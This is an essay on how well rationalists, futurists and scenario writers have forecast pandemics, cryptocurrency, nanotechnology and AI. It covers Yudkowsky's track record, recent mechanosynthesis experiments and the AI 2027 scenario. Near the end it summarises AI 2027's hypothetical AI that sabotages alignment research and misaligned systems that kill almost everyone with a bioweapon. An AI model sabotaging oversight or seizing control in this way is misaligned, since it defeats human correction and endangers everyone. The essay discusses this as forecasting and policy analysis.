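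Rationalists were probably somewhat ahead of the general public but not ahead of the experts. Nobody has compared them with equally educated people who had never heard of LessWrong, which would be necessary to show that their way of thinking made the difference. Expecting a pandemic in February also wasn't strictly a contrarian bet, because many leading epidemiologists expected one too. Masks come closer, since American officials were discouraging healthy people from buying them until the CDC reversed its advice in early April.

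Gregory Lewis, who had argued with Anthis about the moral circle, researches biological risks and has a background in public health. In an April 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that many effective altruists had recognized the danger of COVID-19 well before most non-experts, but he was scathing about their later contributions. He said they rediscovered facts found in most epidemiology textbooks and accused British officials of missing points that the government's scientific advisers had considered weeks earlier. Some recommended cloth masks without mentioning a trial in which health workers who wore them did worse than a control group, although many in the control group wore medical masks. Lewis argued that someone who reaches the right answer by bad reasoning has given no reason to trust their next answer. He has since said that health authorities also made egregious mistakes,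 and that how the two groups compare depends a great deal on which episodes one picks.

Kulveit, who ran a research group that modeled the epidemic, thinks the community was right early about masks but did little with that knowledge. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of a leading American center for health security, yet the rationalists had little effect on American policy. Petr Ludwig, a Czech writer from outside the community, probably did more by promoting homemade masks, which people across Czechia adopted within about a week. Kulveit also says that many members stayed too cautious through 2021, even after vaccination, and that some came to distrust official agencies so much that they ignored the agencies' good research. He says his group could have forecast later waves about three months ahead with $100,000 to $500,000 in June 2020, but no effective altruist funder would pay for it.

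### Cryptocurrency and cryonics

Bitcoin is a cleaner test because we can check the bet against its price. In *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, calls it the easiest test of good judgment that the community could have hoped for. LessWrong's first post on Bitcoin appeared in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents. In it, Gwern Branwen suggested that the price could one day pass $10,000, and quoted another writer's advice to buy a few coins but no more than ten. Ten coins cost about $9 then and were worth $116,000 when Alexander wrote, nearly 13,000 times as much. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of that result would have made the purchase a good bet.

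Alexander used a survey of his blog's readers to find out who had acted on the advice. Among those who had come to the blog from LessWrong, 15 percent had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency by December 2017, and 3 percent had made more than $100,000. Among all readers, 9 percent had made more than $1,000. Alexander himself had agreed with the early posts and searched for how to buy Bitcoin, but gave up because it looked like a lot of work. He gives the community a C and himself an F, because most members had seen the opportunity but hardly anyone took it.

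The survey probably makes the community look a little better than it should, because it reports large gains and leaves out losses. December 2017 was also close to a peak, and the price of Bitcoin fell by about 80 percent within a year. Branwen's reasoning was only partly right. He thought Bitcoin would reach $10,000 only if it became the world's currency, but it reached that price without doing so. Alexander still gives him some credit for comparing the size of the best case with its probability, which is reasonable, since the bet needed only a small chance of success to be worth making.

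The largest cryptocurrency fortune linked to effective altruism ended much worse. Sam Bankman-Fried went into finance to earn money for good causes, founded the exchange FTX and promised to give away most of his wealth. FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving customers and charities without money they were counting on, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

Alexander compares the argument for Bitcoin with the argument for cryonics, which means preserving dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He says that most LessWrong members think it has less than a 10 percent chance of working, but that someone it saved could live forever. If the chance is 5 percent and the cost is $100,000, signing up makes sense for anyone who values the extra life at more than $2 million. Skeptics mostly dispute the 5 percent, because freezing may destroy what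 makes a person who they are, and the company storing the body would have to survive until medicine catches up. Hal Finney, who made some of the first Bitcoin transactions and wrote on LessWrong, had the cryonics organization Alcor preserve his body when he died in 2014.

Only a few hundred people have been cryopreserved so far, and no one has revived any of them. Cryonics therefore can't yet count for or against the community's judgment, and it may not for a century. As a cause it is dormant. It still has believers but attracts very little money for research.

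### Yudkowsky's forecasts

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and many newcomers to the field were taking his word for it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argues that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's evidence is a list of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions.

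In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that atomically precise manufacturing would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought that someone was virtually certain to misuse it, probably causing human extinction. He wanted superintelligence to come first so that it could prevent this, which Garfinkel understands to be a large part of why the institute was founded. His argument is the sixth step of Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder, with a deadline added. The technology still hasn't arrived. In 2001 Yudkowsky's team expected its own AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but called this a guess that depended on funding.

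In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said he expected a small team to find a few deep insights and, with little computing power, write a program that could improve itself and would soon transform the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated how much computing power and knowledge a machine would need. The AI systems of the 2020s learned from enormous amounts of data, using huge numbers of chips, so Hanson was closer to the truth on this point. But Hanson also erred in praising Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

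Garfinkel acknowledges that these examples are "cherry-picked" and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thinks the selection is fair because Yudkowsky's admirers already hear a lot about the successes. No one can calculate an error rate from a list made up only of errors, but the list does show that Yudkowsky has more than once been confident about something dramatic and wrong. His defenders object that he was barely an adult when he made the clearest mistakes and has long since disowned everything he wrote in those years. Garfinkel answers that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles his current forecast about AI, since both predict that a new technology will soon kill everyone. He also says that when Yudkowsky writes about his early errors, he mostly explains why he was slow to worry about AI, not why his forecasts failed.

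Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI risk, replies beneath Garfinkel's post that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that nobody could write a similar post about most other researchers because they have never made big claims. Ngo accepts that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident but would correct for that and still give his ideas a lot of weight, because ideas are scarcer than accurate probabilities. He also points out that effective altruists had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Garfinkel's complaint is that people were deferring to Yudkowsky, but many researchers outside the movement have also moved toward his views.

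Garfinkel responds by separating whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, which matters for generating candidate problems, from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight, which matters for filtering them. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to investigate a problem he raises, but not to adopt his estimate of how likely it is.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, points out in the same discussion that preventing a deadly pandemic has long-term value only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If the chance that AI does so is 99.99 percent, pandemic work keeps only a ten-thousandth of that value, while at 50 percent it keeps half, which is 5,000 times as much. A donor who accepted the higher estimate would probably stop funding the work.

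### How many failures one success can pay for

Ngo's defense depends on how often contrarian bets succeed. The average return on a set of equal bets is the share that succeed multiplied by what each success pays. If one bet in 20 succeeds and pays 100 times its cost, the bettor gets back an average of five dollars for every dollar staked, despite being wrong 95 percent of the time. If only one in 200 succeeds, with the same payoff, the bettor gets back 50 cents per dollar.

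| Share of bets that succeed | Return per dollar if a success pays 100 times its cost | Chance of at least one success in 20 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $5.00 | 64 percent |
| 1 in 100 | $1.00 | 18 percent |
| 1 in 200 | $0.50 | 10 percent |

It is hard to tell from a short record how often someone's contrarian bets succeed. Someone whose bets succeed one time in 20 has a 36 percent chance of no successes in 20 attempts, and would then look like a crank. Exactly one success in 20 attempts is only about four times as likely at that success rate as at a rate of one in 200. The rationalists' record is shorter still, and nobody has listed the failures, which people forget more easily than the successes. Long-range forecasts by professional futurists have often failed too, so there is no obvious standard of comparison.

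The arithmetic also assumes that a failed bet loses only the stake. This was true of the Bitcoin purchase, where someone who bought ten coins in 2011 could lose at most $9, but it is often untrue of attempts to do good. Suppose a project has a 1 in 20 chance of doing good worth 100 times its cost, and a 1 in 100 chance of doing harm worth 500 times its cost. The expected gain is 0.05 × 100, or 5 times the cost, and the expected loss is 0.01 × 500, also 5 times the cost, so the harm, which many people would never think of, cancels the whole benefit.

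Yudkowsky made a contrarian bet of this kind in 1997, when he staked his career on building a superintelligence as soon as possible. He later concluded that if he had succeeded, the machine would have killed everyone.

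## Tracing where a new technology leads: nanotechnology and AI

In 1997 nobody had a superintelligence to study, so Yudkowsky could only reason about what one would do. Vaughan's rule of looking for coming technologies with large consequences relies on the same kind of reasoning. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Choose a technology that known physics seems to allow, even though nobody can build it yet.
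2. Work out what a mature version could do, leaving aside how people would get there.
3. Ask what could go wrong through accidents, deliberate misuse and the side effects of ordinary use.
4. Estimate when it might arrive, what might arrive before it, and how much warning people would have.

Physics helps a great deal in predicting what a mature technology will be able to do, but hardly at all in predicting when it will arrive. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that relates a rocket's speed to its fuel, and used it to show that rockets could reach space. But he couldn't have used it to work out that the first satellite was 54 years away.

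### Good's intelligence explosion and Drexler's replicators

In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

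The argument leaves open how far the improvement would go. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, and each later gain is r times the one before. If r is one half, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20 points. If r is 1.5, the gains grow, and ten generations add more than 1,100 points. People who doubt an intelligence explosion mostly think r would be below one, because good ideas get harder to find or because experiments take time however clever the designer is.

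Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, which was wrong. But he also expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Working out what the machine could do did not settle whether people should want it, and Good changed his mind about that. He opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building one early, but in 1998 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

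The American engineer Eric Drexler applied the method to molecules in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He started from the ribosome, a structure in living cells that makes proteins by joining amino acids in the order given by genetic instructions. Machines that build things molecule by molecule therefore already exist. Drexler imagined artificial ones, called assemblers, that would hold reactive molecules in position and could work with a much wider range of materials than cells do. They would make very strong materials, tiny computers and devices that repair human cells.

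Assemblers could also make more assemblers. Drexler supposed that one could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion. He calculated that with enough raw materials, the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. In practice they would run out of materials or energy long before that, so the calculation shows only how fast a replicator could spread while supplies lasted. Drexler worried that replicators able to feed on living things could reduce the biosphere to dust, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". He also worried that a government could use assemblers to build weapons quickly and in huge numbers. In the same book's chapter on thinking machines, he expects AI systems to speed up engineering enormously.

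### How the two dangers compared in 2002 and 2008

For about two decades, people who studied threats to humanity's survival worried about nanotechnology at least as much as AI. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* lists sudden ways humanity might die out, roughly in order of how likely he thought they were. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, and badly programmed superintelligence. An accident with self-replicating nanomachines, known as grey goo, comes sixth. Bostrom thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a defense against it. He also thought it would be hard to regulate because, unlike nuclear weapons, it would not require rare isotopes or large, easily identified factories.

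In July 2008 the organizers of a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford asked the participants how likely various disasters were before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers:

| Cause of the deaths | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
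| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants gave nanotechnology weapons and AI the same chance of causing extinction, 5 percent, which was higher than for any other risk. They gave nanotechnology weapons a 25 percent chance of killing at least a million people and AI a 10 percent chance. They seem to have thought of an AI catastrophe as nearly all or nothing, since they considered extinction half as likely as a catastrophe that killed at least a million. Their median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19 percent.

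These numbers are weak evidence about the dangers. Sandberg and Bostrom call the survey informal and advise taking it with a grain of salt. They left out people who skipped a question, although some of those people may have meant zero. If 60 people gave answers with a median of 5 percent, and another 60 skipped the question because they thought the chance was zero, the median for all 120 would be close to zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also more likely than other experts to expect them. But the survey is good evidence of what this community believed at the time, and it did not single out AI.

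The participants also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted governments to avoid funding nanotechnology and AI, while others wanted crash programs so that the right people would develop them first. Both positions are on Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder.

### Grey goo and the dispute over feasibility

The idea of grey goo became widely known after the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about self-replicating machines in *Wired* in 2000 and Michael Crichton published a thriller about a swarm of them that kills people. By then governments were spending heavily on "nanotechnology" in a much broader sense, which covered new coatings, particles and chip components. Researchers in those fields had good reason to distance themselves from Drexler.

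In 2004 Drexler himself backed away from the grey goo scenario, calling it "an obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He had just published a paper with Chris Phoenix, who also studied the risks, arguing that factories whose parts do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. Nobody would then have a reason to do the difficult engineering a runaway replicator would need. Drexler now described a machine the size of a desktop printer instead.

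Drexler gave up less than the headlines suggested. He still held that physical law does not forbid runaway replicators, and he said the chief danger was people's deliberate use of the technology in a world of economic and military competition. This moved the concern from accidents to misuse, which Bostrom had already ranked higher. Drexler wished he had given "grey goo" a less catchy name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He thought fear of grey goo had led researchers to deny that molecular manufacturing was possible at all, which made the more likely dangers harder to discuss.

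The scientific dispute was mostly about whether a machine could do chemistry by holding molecules in place. In 2001 Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that the "fingers" needed to control the many atoms in a reaction would not fit in such a tiny space, and that they would stick to whatever they were holding. Drexler replied that his machines would have no fingers and would guide whole molecules into place, much as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as crystalline silicon.

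Official reviews did not settle whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) describes two of them. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, nor any interest in them from mainstream scientists or industry. But only two pages of its report covered the subject, and they mostly discussed the all-purpose assembler rather than Drexler's later factory design. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies spent four pages on the factory design. It found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but said that nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and recommended funding experiments. The committee's verdict seems fairer, because a calculation that breaks no physical law shows that a machine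 isn't obviously impossible, but not that anyone can build it.

Open Philanthropy's staff interviewed five people in 2014 and 2015 and found no consensus either. Drexler and Phoenix thought that a dangerous or transformative version might be possible within a decade, given large investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three thought it was further off. Drexler did not expect factories of this kind within ten years, though, according to notes from a January 2015 conversation. He also said that the technology had no technical research agenda for safe development, while AI already had one. His main suggestion was to build factories that could make only a narrow range of products, so that nobody could use them to make weapons.

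Open Philanthropy concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk. Its staff doubted that policy research would achieve much until experts agreed that the technology was feasible, and the people they interviewed thought that anyone watching the field closely would see dangerous capabilities coming.

### From a stalled experiment to a new one

*What is a Nanofactory?*, by the Nanofactory Collaboration, describes the goal as a machine, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that turns simple feedstocks such as natural gas into large diamond-like objects. The first step is to put a few carbon atoms in a chosen place and get them to bond there. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis, chemistry driven by mechanical positioning rather than by heat or random collisions.

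Around 2010, researchers tried to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and failed because they couldn't get reliable images of the diamond. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal investigated how far this research had got in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), with help from Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who had worked on it. Moriarty had told GiveWell in 2014 (*A conversation with Philip Moriarty*) that no one had yet built a three-dimensional object one atom at a time while controlling the path of every atom. He thought researchers might manage it for very small objects in about 30 years, if all went well, and that silicon looked more promising than diamond because it is easier to prepare in large flat areas.

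By 2022, almost no one was working on the problem. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, 80,000 Hours rates it "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, and cites researcher Ben Snodin's estimate that about one person was working full time on strategy for it. Snodin put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle at 20 to 70 percent, and the chance that it arrives by 2040 at 4 to 5 percent.

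Laboratory work has since started again, on silicon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, describe experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. The researchers scatter tall molecules over a flat piece of silicon. Each molecule stands on three legs and holds a pair of carbon atoms at the top, capped with iodine. A second silicon chip, on which the structure will grow, moves above them. The procedure, at 4 degrees above absolute zero, goes as follows:

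1. Remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip's coating to leave a reactive spot.
2. Knock the iodine off one of the tall molecules.
3. Line the spot up with the exposed carbon and, with the voltage off, lower the chip in steps of 50 trillionths of a meter until a bond forms.
4. Pull the chip away, so that the carbon pair breaks off the molecule and stays on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team arranged nine pairs in an X and stacked more pairs on earlier ones to make chains of four carbon atoms.

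A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), bears on Smalley's sticky fingers objection. The researchers used the same kind of molecule on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it tore a silicon atom off the chip. The carbon's bonds to the molecule and to the chip are almost equally strong, so either can break. The researchers then replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon and shortened the molecule's legs, which gave them a tool that removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. Sticking does occur, but careful design can control what sticks to what, at least in these few reactions.

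The technology still has a very long way to go. Building two four-carbon chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeed 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent of the time, so the whole sequence would work about 70 percent of the time. At 93 percent per step, a 100-step sequence would finish without a mistake less than once in a thousand tries. Blue and colleagues could remove some stray atoms afterwards, which they call a preliminary form of error correction, but their longest sequences were about ten steps.

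Speed is a larger obstacle. A machine that placed one carbon pair every second would need about 800 trillion years to place a gram. Drexler plans for each device to perform more than a million operations a second, and for a factory to make a kilogram in under three hours. If each operation placed one carbon atom, the factory would need about 5,000 trillion devices working at once. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for supporters of cryonics, who hope that such machines could repair frozen bodies, notes that Drexler never denied the need for many reactions, error correction and automation. But the experiments so far have tested only whether positioned chemistry can work at all.

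Drexler has long favored a different route, which begins with proteins and other biological molecules working in water and moves step by step to harder materials. AI has made this easier, since programs can now predict a protein's shape from its sequence and design new proteins to order. *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, an essay on Drexler's Substack, argues that this removes a major obstacle, though the chain of developments still needed "remains long". Better protein design doesn't resolve the doubt that Richard Jones, a physicist, raised about the later part of the route when Open Philanthropy interviewed him in 2014. He said it was completely unclear how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, though he couldn't rule it out.

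80,000 Hours had argued that the problem could wait, partly because there would very likely be warning signs, such as companies forming to work on the technology. The paper by Blue and colleagues has 58 authors, all from one company, so that sign has now appeared. This is a reason to look at the subject again, but not to expect factories soon, since Moriarty's rough date for building small objects one atom at a time was 2044.

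### Why AI pulled ahead

AI has advanced much faster since 2008. In 2012 a neural network misclassified 15 percent of the images in a leading contest, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. Researchers then found that larger networks trained on more data kept improving in a fairly predictable way. By late 2026 AI systems had settled well-known open problems in mathematics, could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had more than a billion users. They also write most of the code and do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies. This is the beginning of the loop that Good described, though nobody yet knows whether each gain will make the next one larger.

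Four differences help explain why AI raced ahead of nanotechnology. The table shows what an observer could have known in 2008.

| Difference | Atomically precise manufacturing in 2008 | AI in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototypes | Researchers could push single atoms around on a surface | Programs beat the best chess players, and driverless cars had finished a 60-mile test course |
| Measurable progress | No agreed measure | Chess ratings and error rates for speech and text, but no measure of general ability |
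| Profit at each step | No product from the early steps | Search, advertising and spam filters already made or saved money |
| Agreement on feasibility | Disputed by chemists and left open by official reviews | Few scientists thought human-level AI physically impossible, though many thought it remote |

AI and nanotechnology differed most clearly in whether early prototypes could make money. A slightly better speech recognizer is worth slightly more to a company, so businesses had a reason to pay for the next improvement. But a machine that places ten atoms sells no better than one that places five. The 2015 US budget included more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in the broad sense, but Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort toward atomically precise manufacturing. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare for the technology, had an income of about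 $800,000 in 2013.

AI was also visibly more feasible than nanotechnology. Both have a working example in nature, but the human brain is direct evidence that matter can think, while the ribosome shows only that machines can assemble soft molecules in water, not that a dry, hard, desk-sized factory could make large objects.

Measurable progress became an advantage for AI only later. In 2008 AI had good measures of narrow skills, but no one knew that a single method would work for images, language, games and protein shapes, or that its results would improve so steadily with more computing power. The link between spending and ability became clear mostly after 2012, and it persuaded companies to invest on the scale they do now. AI also had a long record of missed forecasts, including Good's, and funders had twice lost patience and cut support. An observer who judged technologies by whether their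 promoters had kept to schedule would have dismissed both nanotechnology and AI.

So the evidence available in 2008 justified judging AI more likely than nanotechnology to arrive soon, by a wider margin than the participants in Oxford did. It did not justify confidence that AI would arrive within 20 years. These four tests are also easier to pick now than they would have been then, because everyone knows which technology they have to favor.

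The tests also don't measure whether a technology is dangerous. Profit attracts investment in a technology but not necessarily in making it safe, which is why AI safety could stay neglected while AI grew. Nanotechnology had neither a profitable product to speed it up nor a specific hazard for researchers to study. It looks a little stronger on the same tests in 2026 than it did in 2008. It has working prototypes of single reactions and success rates that researchers can track from year to year, but it still earns little, and whether it can work at scale is still disputed.

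### How well long-range forecasters do

Tracing where a technology leads depends on forecasting, and people who forecast technology decades ahead have a mixed record at best. Yudkowsky's guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 was one of many misses. The programmer Dan Luu graded well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list, counting a prediction as right only if it was right as written. None of those with enough precise predictions to score got more than about 10 percent right. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for putting dates on his forecasts about computers and human lifespans, got 7 percent.

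Scores this low partly reflect strict grading. *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a reply posted on LessWrong, points out that an unlikely event predicted for 2010 that happens in 2011 is technically a miss, but very different from an event that never happens. For someone looking for neglected problems, a year's error hardly matters. The reply also describes how volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, most of which failed under either of two standards. Three count as true if the average grade has to be close to "true", and 14 do if "true" only has to be the most common grade.

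Karnofsky reached a more favorable verdict in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for science fiction rather than forecasting, which should avoid selecting people remembered for being right. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, excluding those the graders found ambiguous or a near miss. The last column is the total minus the predictions about what technology could do.

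| Writer | Right, all predictions | Right, what technology could do | Right, how technology would affect the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers were better at predicting what technology could do than what people would do with it. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the history of nanotechnology, in which Drexler's calculations have held up better than the grey goo scenario. If the pattern is general, predictions of a technology's capabilities deserve more trust than predictions of its consequences.

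The scores depend heavily on judgment. Counting ambiguous cases and near misses as wrong lowers Asimov to 35 percent, Clarke to 40 and Heinlein to 28. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's essay, a reader disputes the grade for Heinlein's 1949 remark that space travel was much less than 50 years away. The graders marked it wrong because they took him to mean travel for ordinary people. The person who collected the data admits that most of the predictions are far vaguer than modern forecasting questions. Another reader suspects that writers whose predictions soon looked ridiculous never become classics, so the choice of these three may still favor good forecasters.

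Karnofsky thinks present forecasts about AI should do better than these writers did, because the forecasters survey experts, weigh objections and state probabilities. The commenter johnswentworth expects them to do somewhat worse, since researchers at institutions also try to look respectable. His example is Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation of nanotechnology, which devoted much of its discussion of feasibility to official reviews. The complaint about the staff's method is reasonable, but their main conclusion, that nanotechnology was not yet a significant risk, has held up for more than ten years.

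The better forecasters in Luu's comparison knew their subjects in detail and reviewed their own mistakes, whereas the futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. The better forecasters included Microsoft executives of the 1990s, who foresaw that the web browser could become more important than the operating system. Luu picked these people from memory as examples of good forecasting, so their success doesn't show that detailed knowledge is enough. There is a similar contrast in nanotechnology, where Kurzweil expected advanced forms in the 2030s, while Moriarty, who did the experiments, doubted this and was right that silicon would be the easier place to start. Experts can also be too skeptical about their own fields. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", but the United States dropped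 two atomic bombs on Japan 12 years later.

The most accurate forecaster Luu assessed was Caplan, the economist who asked what posterity will condemn. He had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Betting this way is a good way to avoid being wrong, but it rarely gives early warning of a large change. In January 2023 Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on at least five of six of his economics exams by 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on one of the exams.

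## Writing detailed scenarios of the future

Each of Caplan's bets concerns a single checkable claim, but a scenario writer has to commit to dozens of claims at once, including some on subjects that nobody has thought to bet on. Military planners were writing scenarios in the 1950s, and computing researchers have recently taken up the method. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, found 59 papers from the decade to January 2025 that use scenarios to explore new technologies, with an average of two a year up to 2020 and 15 in 2024. One of the five purposes they identify is to anticipate threats and risks, which is why someone searching for neglected problems would write a scenario.

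### One year at a time

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about how AI would develop over the next five years. He was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and later joined OpenAI. He worked as follows:

1. Write a history of 2022, as detailed and realistic as possible.
2. Suppose that all of it has happened, and write the history of 2023 that would most plausibly follow.
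3. Continue in the same way, one year at a time.
4. Replace any part if a clearly more plausible version with as much detail comes to mind.

The second step keeps the story consistent and leads the writer to questions that a forecaster can ignore. By 2026 in Kokotajlo's story, huge numbers of people are talking to chatbots. Some will ask whether the chatbots have feelings, so the companies have to decide how the chatbots should answer. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he thought of this question only when he reached that part of the story. He expected companies to begin with flat denials and then, under market pressure, to allow more interesting answers.

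Kokotajlo wrote the story for a workshop connected with the AI Vignettes Project, which the research group AI Impacts ran to collect concrete histories of the future. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists several aims, including checking that abstract views, such as predictions of extinction and proposals for avoiding it, have at least one believable concrete version. The project also aims to notice themes that recur across stories and to fill in the range of possible futures, so that people don't think only about the few they already know. Participants write a draft, ask others what is unrealistic about it, revise it, and repeat until few objections remain.

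The weakness of this cycle is that critics may stop objecting because they share the author's outlook. AI Impacts also says it had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set of stories, so a theme may recur in them because it is common among the writers rather than because it is likely to happen.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced a much longer sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It continues the history up to superintelligence. The team wrote one period at a time, starting with the period to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then threw everything away and started again. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments and companies and act out how events might go.

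In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals its best model in February 2027, which tightens the race between the two countries. By the end of that year, AI far surpasses the best humans at every mental task. Researchers find signs that the newest system is sabotaging work on alignment, someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, they vote to continue, and misaligned AI systems kill almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. In the other, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, which happens to work. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach this level, but their median estimates were later.

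Choosing the most likely event at each step can make a detailed scenario unrealistically calm. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, gives the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. An extraordinary event is unlikely in any one month, so a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will describe two years without one. But the chance of at least one extraordinary event in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. A realistic scenario therefore needs some surprises, even though each particular surprise probably won't occur. Lifland thinks AI 2027 may have had too few.

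### Gaps that detail exposes

AI Futures Project also uses stories to test policies. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, it challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether every company and government has already done whatever best serves its interests. This quickly exposes the gaps in vague proposals. Gwern Branwen, for example, asks people who want the United States to beat China to advanced AI what the country would do with a year's lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China access or just enjoy the growth, but a slogan about winning the race doesn't specify which.

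The group found a gap in its own plan while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before AI can do all the work of the best programmers. Neither country would trust the other to keep the agreement without a way to check, and much of the technology for checking did not exist. The writers went back and added a crash program to develop it, which they called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. They say this also changed their real policy priorities. If, for example, the tools take two years to build and the pause has to begin in mid-2028, somebody has to start building them by mid-2026. A list of desirable policies could include both a pause and verification without showing that work on verification has to start years before the pause.

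Another example is liability law, which makes AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses a system called Agent-4 to make its research 50 times faster, without knowing whether the system is aligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can continue and risk losing control, or stop and lose its lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but the group argues that it has little effect on this decision, because if the company loses control, there may be no working court left to award damages.

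This result depends on the story chosen. The group accepts that liability could matter a lot if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, since courts would still be there to enforce the law. A law could also influence the decision about Agent-4 if it required companies to insure against harm from systems they use internally, because an insurer would want evidence of safety beforehand. The exercise is therefore better at showing which version of a policy would matter than at showing that the policy is useless. For small measures, the group suggests asking how far the expected future has to be distorted before the measure makes a difference.

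Scenario writers sometimes learn most from an ending they cannot make realistic. Lifland says the AI 2027 team tried for a while to write a hopeful ending in which solving alignment took much longer than two or three months, but could not find a course of international events that seemed realistic and allowed that much time. They learned from this that time for cooperation would be scarce if nobody prepared for it in advance.

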